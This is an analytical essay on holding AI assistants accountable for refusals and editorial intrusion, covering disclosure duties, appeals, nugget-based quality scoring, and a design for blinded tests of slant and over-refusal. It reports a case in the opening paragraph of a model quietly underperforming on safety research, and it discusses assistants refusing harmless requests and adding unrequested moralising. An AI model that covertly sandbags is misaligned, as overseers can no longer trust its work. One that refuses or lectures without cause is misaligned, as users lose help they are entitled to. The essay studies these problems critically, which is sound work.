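The duty to disclose that something has been withheld carries over most fully from search engines to assistants, and it matters more for assistants. A page that Google delists still exists, and another query may find it, but readers of a fluent answer can't see that a fact is missing. The duty also applies to work that users delegate. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and acknowledged that for many of those tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right.

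Sometimes the notice itself would reveal what the assistant is meant to protect. For example, "I can't discuss John Smith's conviction" would reveal that he has one. Google addressed this problem in Europe by showing a general notice on searches for most names, whether or not it had removed anything. An assistant could likewise say that it leaves some personal information out of answers about private individuals.

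An assistant should also give the true reason for a refusal. A user who is told "I can't" rather than "I won't" may believe that the model lacks the information and conclude that nobody has it. If a company rule is the reason, the reply should name the rule and link to it if the developer has published it. Citing the rule would also avoid passing moral judgement on users who ask harmless questions. Li and colleagues found that models seldom cited their developers' rules, although those rules presumably caused many of the refusals.

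An operator that argues a refusal does little harm because the information is easy to search for should tell the user where to look. A chatbot doesn't show a list of other results, so it has to name a source, such as the election office's website. This duty doesn't apply when the information itself is dangerous, but the assistant can still offer safe help, such as a crisis line.

Appeals are the hardest to transfer. A delisting is a lasting decision about one page, which a reviewer can reverse. But a refusal may disappear when the user rewords the question, and users who need an answer today won't wait weeks for a ruling. It makes more sense to appeal the rule behind a refusal than the single reply. Users could report refusals with one click, people could review a sample of the reports, and the operator could change rules that repeatedly block harmless questions. Politicians whom an assistant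 won't discuss and publishers whose subjects it avoids should also be able to complain, as site owners can when Google delists their pages.

Operators would also have to publish figures on refusals because, as Liu and colleagues point out, outsiders can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user sees a refusal. Conversations are too private to publish in a log like Google's copyright database, but a company could report how often its assistant refuses by topic, language and reason. The company's count would miss omissions it hadn't noticed, so outside researchers would still need to ask the assistant the same questions in several languages. Where a government requires the assistant to withhold information, the company may not be free to explain this or hear an appeal, and outside testing may be the only way for users to find out.

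## Measuring answer quality and editorial intrusion separately

Counting refusals doesn't measure the quality of the answers an assistant does give. An assistant can get every fact right and still lecture its users. If a tester combines accuracy and lecturing into one score, nobody can tell which fault lowered it. Search researchers have measured quality for decades, but most of their methods rely on a ranked list of results.

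### How researchers measure search quality

A test collection is a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The best known come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has supported for more than 30 years. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent collection. NIST's assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts of a long question they answered. A passage that covered one part earned a 2, and one that covered four or more earned a 4.

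Discounted gain converts such grades into a score for a whole ranking. Each grade g counts for less the further down the list it appears:

Discounted gain = Σ_r g_r / log₂(r + 1)

Suppose a search engine returns three pages with grades 4, 0 and 2, in that order. Their discounted gain is 4 + 0 + 2/2 = 5. The best possible order, 4, 2, 0, would score 5.26, so the normalised score is 5/5.26 = 0.95. The worst order, 0, 2, 4, would get a normalised score of 0.62. On this scale, the best entry in the 2025 track scored 0.69 over its top 30 passages, and a traditional word-matching method scored 0.35.

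Search metrics can give less weight to lower-ranked results, but a written answer has no ranks. A tester could give earlier sentences more weight, but the third sentence may contain the warning that makes the first one safe to act on. Judgements are also harder to reuse because an assistant writes new text each time, whereas an assessor's grade for a page applies to every search engine that returns it.

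Clicks are cheaper to collect than assessors' judgments, and they come from the people who needed the information. But they are biased, because people tend to click whatever is at the top. *Investigating Search Bias* (Wright, 2011) discusses data in which the first result drew 72% of clicks on average. It is therefore informative when a lower result gets more clicks than the first. For the query "email", Google listed its own Gmail first, but Gmail got 29% of the clicks and Yahoo Mail, in second place, got 54%. An assistant's log rarely contains such evidence. A user who reads an answer and leaves may be satisfied or misled, and the log is the same in both cases.

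### Scoring answers by nuggets

If a tester can't reuse judgements of whole answers, she can list in advance the facts that a good answer should contain. TREC first scored answers this way in 2003 and calls each fact a nugget. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, explain how the 2024 track revived the method for generated answers:

1. Assessors find the documents that are at least related to the question.
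2. From those documents, they write a list of nuggets, and label each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is merely worth having.
3. They read each answer and mark every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The wording does not have to match.
4. They divide the number of fully supported vital nuggets by the number of vital nuggets.

Suppose the list for the Sudafed question has two vital nuggets, that the drug is safe for the baby and that it may reduce milk supply, and two okay ones, that it contains pseudoephedrine and that it can cause irritability. An answer that omits only the effect on milk supply contains three of the four nuggets, or 75%, but only half of the vital ones. The vital score better reflects the importance of what the mother wasn't told.

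NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of nuggets from scratch, and about an hour to edit a list drafted by a model. Because this work is slow, Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o write the nuggets and mark the answers, and compared its results with the assessors' on 56 questions and 45 entries.

Automatic scoring agreed with human scoring more closely on average scores than on single questions. When entries were ranked by average score, Kendall's tau was 0.887 against scoring in which people had edited the nuggets (the listed facts) and marked the answers. Ties aside, the two methods agreed on about 94% of pairs. Against fully manual scoring, tau was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs, though on only 20 questions. For individual questions, the average tau ranged from 0.360 to 0.539. Automatic scoring can therefore identify the better of two systems over many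 questions, but it is a poor guide to which of two answers to a single question, such as one about Sudafed, is better. When people edited the nuggets and the model only marked the answers, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.490 to 0.662, so a tester with a limited budget should spend it on having people edit the list of facts.

Models also differ from people in strictness, sometimes marking more harshly and sometimes more leniently. On identical nuggets in 2024, people marked 35.6% as fully supported and GPT-4o marked 27.2%. In 2025 the track used GPT-4.1, which gave all 20 hand-marked entries higher scores than people had. The best of them got 39% from people and 48% from the model. A nugget score therefore means little unless the judge is named, and scores from different judges are not comparable. The track ran again in 2026, and *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) is one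 team's account of its entry.

Nugget scores measure only how much of the required content an answer includes. TREC checks citations separately, using versions of the recall and precision measures used in attribution audits. It also limits answers to 400 words, but an answer within that limit can include every nugget and also moralize without losing points.

### What users reward

Another approach is to ask people which answer they prefer. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues built a website that showed users two answers from anonymous assistants with web search. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, so the votes cover the recommendations and analyses that most fact-based tests leave out.

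The votes contain information about answer quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search lost to models with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties, and the difference was clearest on factual questions. Three experts reviewed a sample of 100 cases and, excluding ties, agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since only the user knows what she wanted.

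Users also preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. Miroyan and colleagues then had a model check whether the cited pages supported the text in about 800 conversations, and estimated how each kind of citation was associated with winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, where zero means no association. A coefficient of 0.27 means that one more unit on the study's normalised scale raises an even chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the text had no significant association with winning.

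Users therefore appear to reward citations that do not support the text almost as much as those that do. The study can't prove that the citations caused the votes, because answers with many irrelevant links may have been more complete in other ways. But a developer that trained a model on these votes would have little reason to remove irrelevant links.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) observed 21 specialists in 90-minute sessions for *Search Engines in the AI Era*, a study presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Each participant used Google and one of three assistants (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). They asked technical questions from their own fields and questions about public debates, and thought aloud as they read.

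All 21 participants found citations that misrepresented their sources, and all wanted more detail. Sixteen thought the answers were too confident. Nineteen complained of one-sided answers to the debate questions, but this is harder to interpret because a question like "Why should zoos exist?" arguably asks for one side. Some participants had a stronger complaint, because they opened the cited pages and found arguments on both sides when the assistant had used only one.

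Participants clicked on about one source per question with an assistant and about four with Google, partly because the assistants showed only about four sources on average. They also checked more when the question went against their view, clicking on an average of 1.72 sources, compared with 0.48 when it agreed with their view. People who share an answer's slant are therefore the least likely to discover it, which seriously weakens any test that relies on users' approval.

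### Four measures of intrusion

Editorial intrusion means additions, omissions, slant or refusals that neither the request nor the evidence calls for. Each needs its own count and point of comparison.

| Part | What to count | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested additions | Share of an answer's words spent on them | What the user asked and needs to know |
| Omission of central facts | Share of available vital nuggets left out | The same share on similar but uncontroversial questions |
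| Slant | One side's share of the nuggets in the answer | That side's share of the nuggets in the evidence |
| Unjustified refusal | Share of harmless requests refused | Zero, and the rate for mirrored requests |

Some caveats are part of a good answer, so a tester has to separate them from intrusions before counting words. Caveats that pass the materiality test go on the nugget list, and an assistant that leaves one out scores lower on quality. The rest count as additions. Raters should make the list before they read any answers. Otherwise, they may decide that whatever a fluent answer includes was necessary. Moral comment also counts as part of the answer when the user asked a moral question.

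An omitted fact lowers the nugget score whatever the reason for the omission. The omission counts as editorial intrusion only if the assistant had access to the fact, for instance in the pages it retrieved, and omits facts of that kind more often than it normally omits facts. Suppose an assistant leaves out 20% of the vital facts it retrieves about politicians' careers and 45% of those about their crimes. If the answers were equally long, the 25-point difference suggests a cause other than brevity.

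Slant can be measured by comparing the share of favourable nuggets in an answer with the share in the evidence. If six of the ten nuggets in the evidence favour a tax and four count against it, an answer with five favourable nuggets and one unfavourable is 83% favourable, 23 percentage points more than the evidence. This comparison doesn't penalise an assistant for reporting lopsided evidence on a question such as climate change. It doesn't cover wording, so raters still have to mark loaded terms and arguments slipped into the last sentence.

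To measure refusals, testers can use harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks and follow paired-prompt political tests in writing the same request from two sides. They should report both the overall refusal rate and the gap in refusal rates between the sides, because an assistant could close the gap by refusing everyone more often.

In this example with invented figures, two assistants each answer a question about a proposed wealth tax in 200 words. A tester also sends each assistant 200 harmless requests, 100 for help arguing for the tax and 100 matching ones for help arguing against it.

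| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Nuggets in the answer | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Words of unrequested moral comment | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 of 200 |
| Refusals to argue for the tax | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Refusals to argue against it | 12 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Gap between the sides | 8 points | 0 points |

The two answers are equal in quality when measured by nuggets, but A is more intrusive. A fifth of its answer is comment nobody asked for, and it refuses opponents of the tax three times as often as supporters. B also erred by refusing eight harmless requests.

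The four parts of intrusion should be reported separately, not added into one score. Adding them would require deciding how many words of moralising equal one refusal, and the definition of intrusion gives no basis for that choice, just as the definition of relevance gives none for weighting popularity against detail. A user who wants a quick fact may care most about padding, and a campaigner about refusals, so both need the separate figures.

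### Who sets the baseline

Each of these measures depends on a baseline, and an earlier dispute about search engines shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Edelman and Lockwood's *Measuring Bias in "Organic" Web Search* (January 2011) used competing search engines. They reasoned that if Google linked to its own services more often than other engines linked to them, the excess was evidence of favouritism. They found that Google linked to them more than three times as often.

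Wright objected that search engines use different algorithms, that their results can differ without bias, and that people who choose Google may like its services. He also criticised the sample, 32 queries picked because they were likely to bring up Google's own content. In *Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias* (2011), Wright reran the same queries and added Blekko, a small search engine with no reason to favour Google or Microsoft. For 21.9% of the queries, Google put its own content first when neither rival did. In *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (2011), Wright used 1,000 random queries from a released log, and the figure fell to 6.7%. Microsoft's Bing did the same with its own content for 14.3%.

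Edelman replied in *Revisiting Search Bias at Google* that there was no "natural basis of comparison", because Blekko and the other small engines each had far less than 1% of the market. He added that random logs contain many odd searches, such as "dog who urinate on everything", while favouritism on short, popular queries affects far more people. Neither man was neutral. Google told The Register (2011) that Edelman was a longtime paid consultant for Microsoft, and Wright's 2012 article with Manne disclosed a grant from a centre that had received money from Google.

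A random sample is better for estimating how often favouritism occurs, and a targeted one is better for finding it where an operator has most to gain. Neither shows whether an engine listed its own service first because the service was better. The clicks on Gmail and Yahoo Mail are better evidence on that question, since they suggest that many users would have preferred the opposite order. Edelman and Lockwood took them as evidence that Google's ranking harmed users, while Wright answered that users had plainly still reached Yahoo. If an assistant recommended only Gmail, users would have no second link to click, so there would be no comparable click data.

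Comparing assistants with one another provides an even weaker baseline than comparing search engines. Developers train assistants on much of the same text, so they may share a slant, and the one that differs from the rest may be the accurate one. The four measures instead compare an answer with the request, the evidence, and the same assistant's treatment of the other side.

Somebody still has to choose the evidence, and nuggets drawn from web pages will reflect any slant in those pages. A supporter and an opponent of a wealth tax may also disagree about which facts are vital. One solution is for each side to write its own list and to publish both scores. If an assistant covered eight of the ten facts on the supporters' list and five of the ten on the opponents', readers could see the gap and inspect the lists to judge whether the evidence justifies it.

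### Checking the judges

Model judges make large tests affordable, but a biased judge is a bigger problem when measuring intrusion than when measuring quality. If a judge is equally strict with every system, the ranking of systems doesn't change. But a test of intrusion compares answers on two sides of an issue, so a judge that is stricter with one side creates a false gap between them.

Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers to each side contain moralising, and the judge misses 10% of the cases aimed at one side and 30% of those aimed at the other. The measured rates will be 18% and 14%, a false gap of four percentage points. Asking more questions would make this gap look more certain without correcting it.

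The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each side and calculate the judge's errors separately for each. Zhou and colleagues add that a model judge should never be its own standard of correctness, and that testers should say where a model assisted the human raters.

People's agreement needs checking too, and the raw percentage can flatter them. If two raters each mark 10% of passages as moralising at random, they will agree on 82% of passages by chance, mostly because neither marked them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

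κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 90% of passages, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Low agreement may come from careless raters or an unclear definition, but people with different politics may also disagree about what counts as moralising.

### How many answers a test needs

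An assistant can give different answers to the same question minutes apart. Sielinski (2026), who works for the vendor IQRush, measured this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* by repeatedly sending Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini the same sets of 200 shopping queries. For each pair of answers to the same query, he divided the number of websites cited in both by the number cited in at least one. The median was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity. Two Gemini answers to the same query almost never cited exactly the same sites.

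A single round of questions can therefore mislead. In one sample of 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World 6.0%. The plausible ranges overlapped (5.5–12.5% and 4.0–8.0%), so the sample alone didn't establish which site SearchGPT cited more. Repeating the test over 25 rounds at ten-minute intervals made this clearer, as Tom's Guide led with a fairly steady share. The pages would barely have changed in those four hours, so most of the variation came from the assistants.

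The worked example has the same weakness. With 100 requests on each side, an observed gap of 8 points could reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. A tester would detect a true 8-point gap only a little more than half the time. The table gives the number of different prompts needed on each side for an 80% chance of detection, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Refusal rates on the two sides | Gap | Prompts needed on each side |
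|---|---|---|
| 12% and 4% | 8 points | 180 |
| 8% and 4% | 4 points | 550 |
| 6% and 4% | 2 points | 1,860 |

New prompts add more information than repeated ones because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, asking 100 prompts ten times each gives about as much information as asking 180 prompts once each, but takes 1,000 answers instead of 180. Repetition is useful, though, for finding out how an assistant treats one important question. About 100 runs are enough to estimate how often it mentions milk supply to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 runs to within 5.

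Measuring unrequested additions takes fewer answers, because the share of an answer's words that are unrequested provides more information than a yes-or-no rating. If that share typically varies by 15 percentage points from one answer to the next, about 140 answers from each assistant are enough to detect an average difference of 5 percentage points.

### A test with blinded raters

A fair test of several assistants on contested questions could combine these methods as follows.

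1. *Choose the questions.* Draw some at random from real use and pick others because an operator or a government might want to influence the answers. Report the two groups separately. Write at least 180 mirrored pairs, and publish the plan before collecting any answers.
2. *List the facts.* For a smaller set of questions, have people on each side of the dispute and a subject specialist write the nuggets, mark the vital ones and label which side each favours. At TREC's pace, lists for 60 questions would take one person 150 hours from scratch or 60 hours from a model's drafts. Drafts may influence the people editing them, so some lists should be written without any.
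3. *Collect the answers.* Use the finished products, with new accounts and in more than one language, and ask a few important questions 100 times each. Save the text, the date and the cited pages, since both may change.
4. *Hide the source.* Remove the assistants' names and any telltale formatting. Give the two halves of a mirrored pair to different raters, so that nobody can adjust one mark to match the other.
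5. *Separate the tasks.* One panel marks nuggets and another marks intrusions. A rater annoyed by a lecture might otherwise mark down the facts as well.
6. *Mix the raters.* Have at least two people from each side of the dispute mark every passage independently, with "unresolved" as an option. Calculate their agreement from these original marks, before they discuss any differences.
7. *Publish the results.* Give the quality score and the four intrusion measures separately, with their margins of error.

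A passage should count as a clear intrusion if most raters on both sides mark it. This protects assistants from partisans who call every unwelcome fact biased, but it can miss a slant that only one side notices. The tester should also publish each side's marks. Readers ought to know if 80% of the tax's opponents and 10% of its supporters object to a phrase, even though the phrase doesn't count towards the main figure.

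Blinding will never be perfect, because raters may recognise an assistant's style and will always know which side a speech supports. Comparing the marks of raters who guessed the assistant correctly with those of raters who didn't would show how much recognising the assistant affects the marks.

### What outsiders would need

Anyone with an account can measure additions and refusals. Omissions and slant are harder, because a tester who has only the finished answer can't tell whether the assistant found a fact and dropped it or never found it. For a representative sample of answers, outsiders would need:

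- the searches the model ran, and the pages it retrieved, including those it did not cite;
- the version of the model, the instructions it received and any filter that changed the answer;
- counts of real questions by topic and language, so that testers can weight their own questions realistically;
- advance notice of model changes, or access to a fixed version, so that an assistant doesn't change halfway through a test.

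Some of this can clearly be shared, since Miroyan and colleagues published the retrieved addresses and the models' records of their working along with the conversations, with users' consent. Operators have better grounds for withholding private conversations, but testers can ask their own questions and need only the records those questions produce. In Europe, vetted researchers may be able to obtain some of these records through the data access that comes with ChatGPT's designation as a search engine. Elsewhere, they depend on what operators choose to release, and an operator that selects the sample could leave out its worst answers. Testers should therefore choose the questions and times themselves, and request the records only after receiving the answers.
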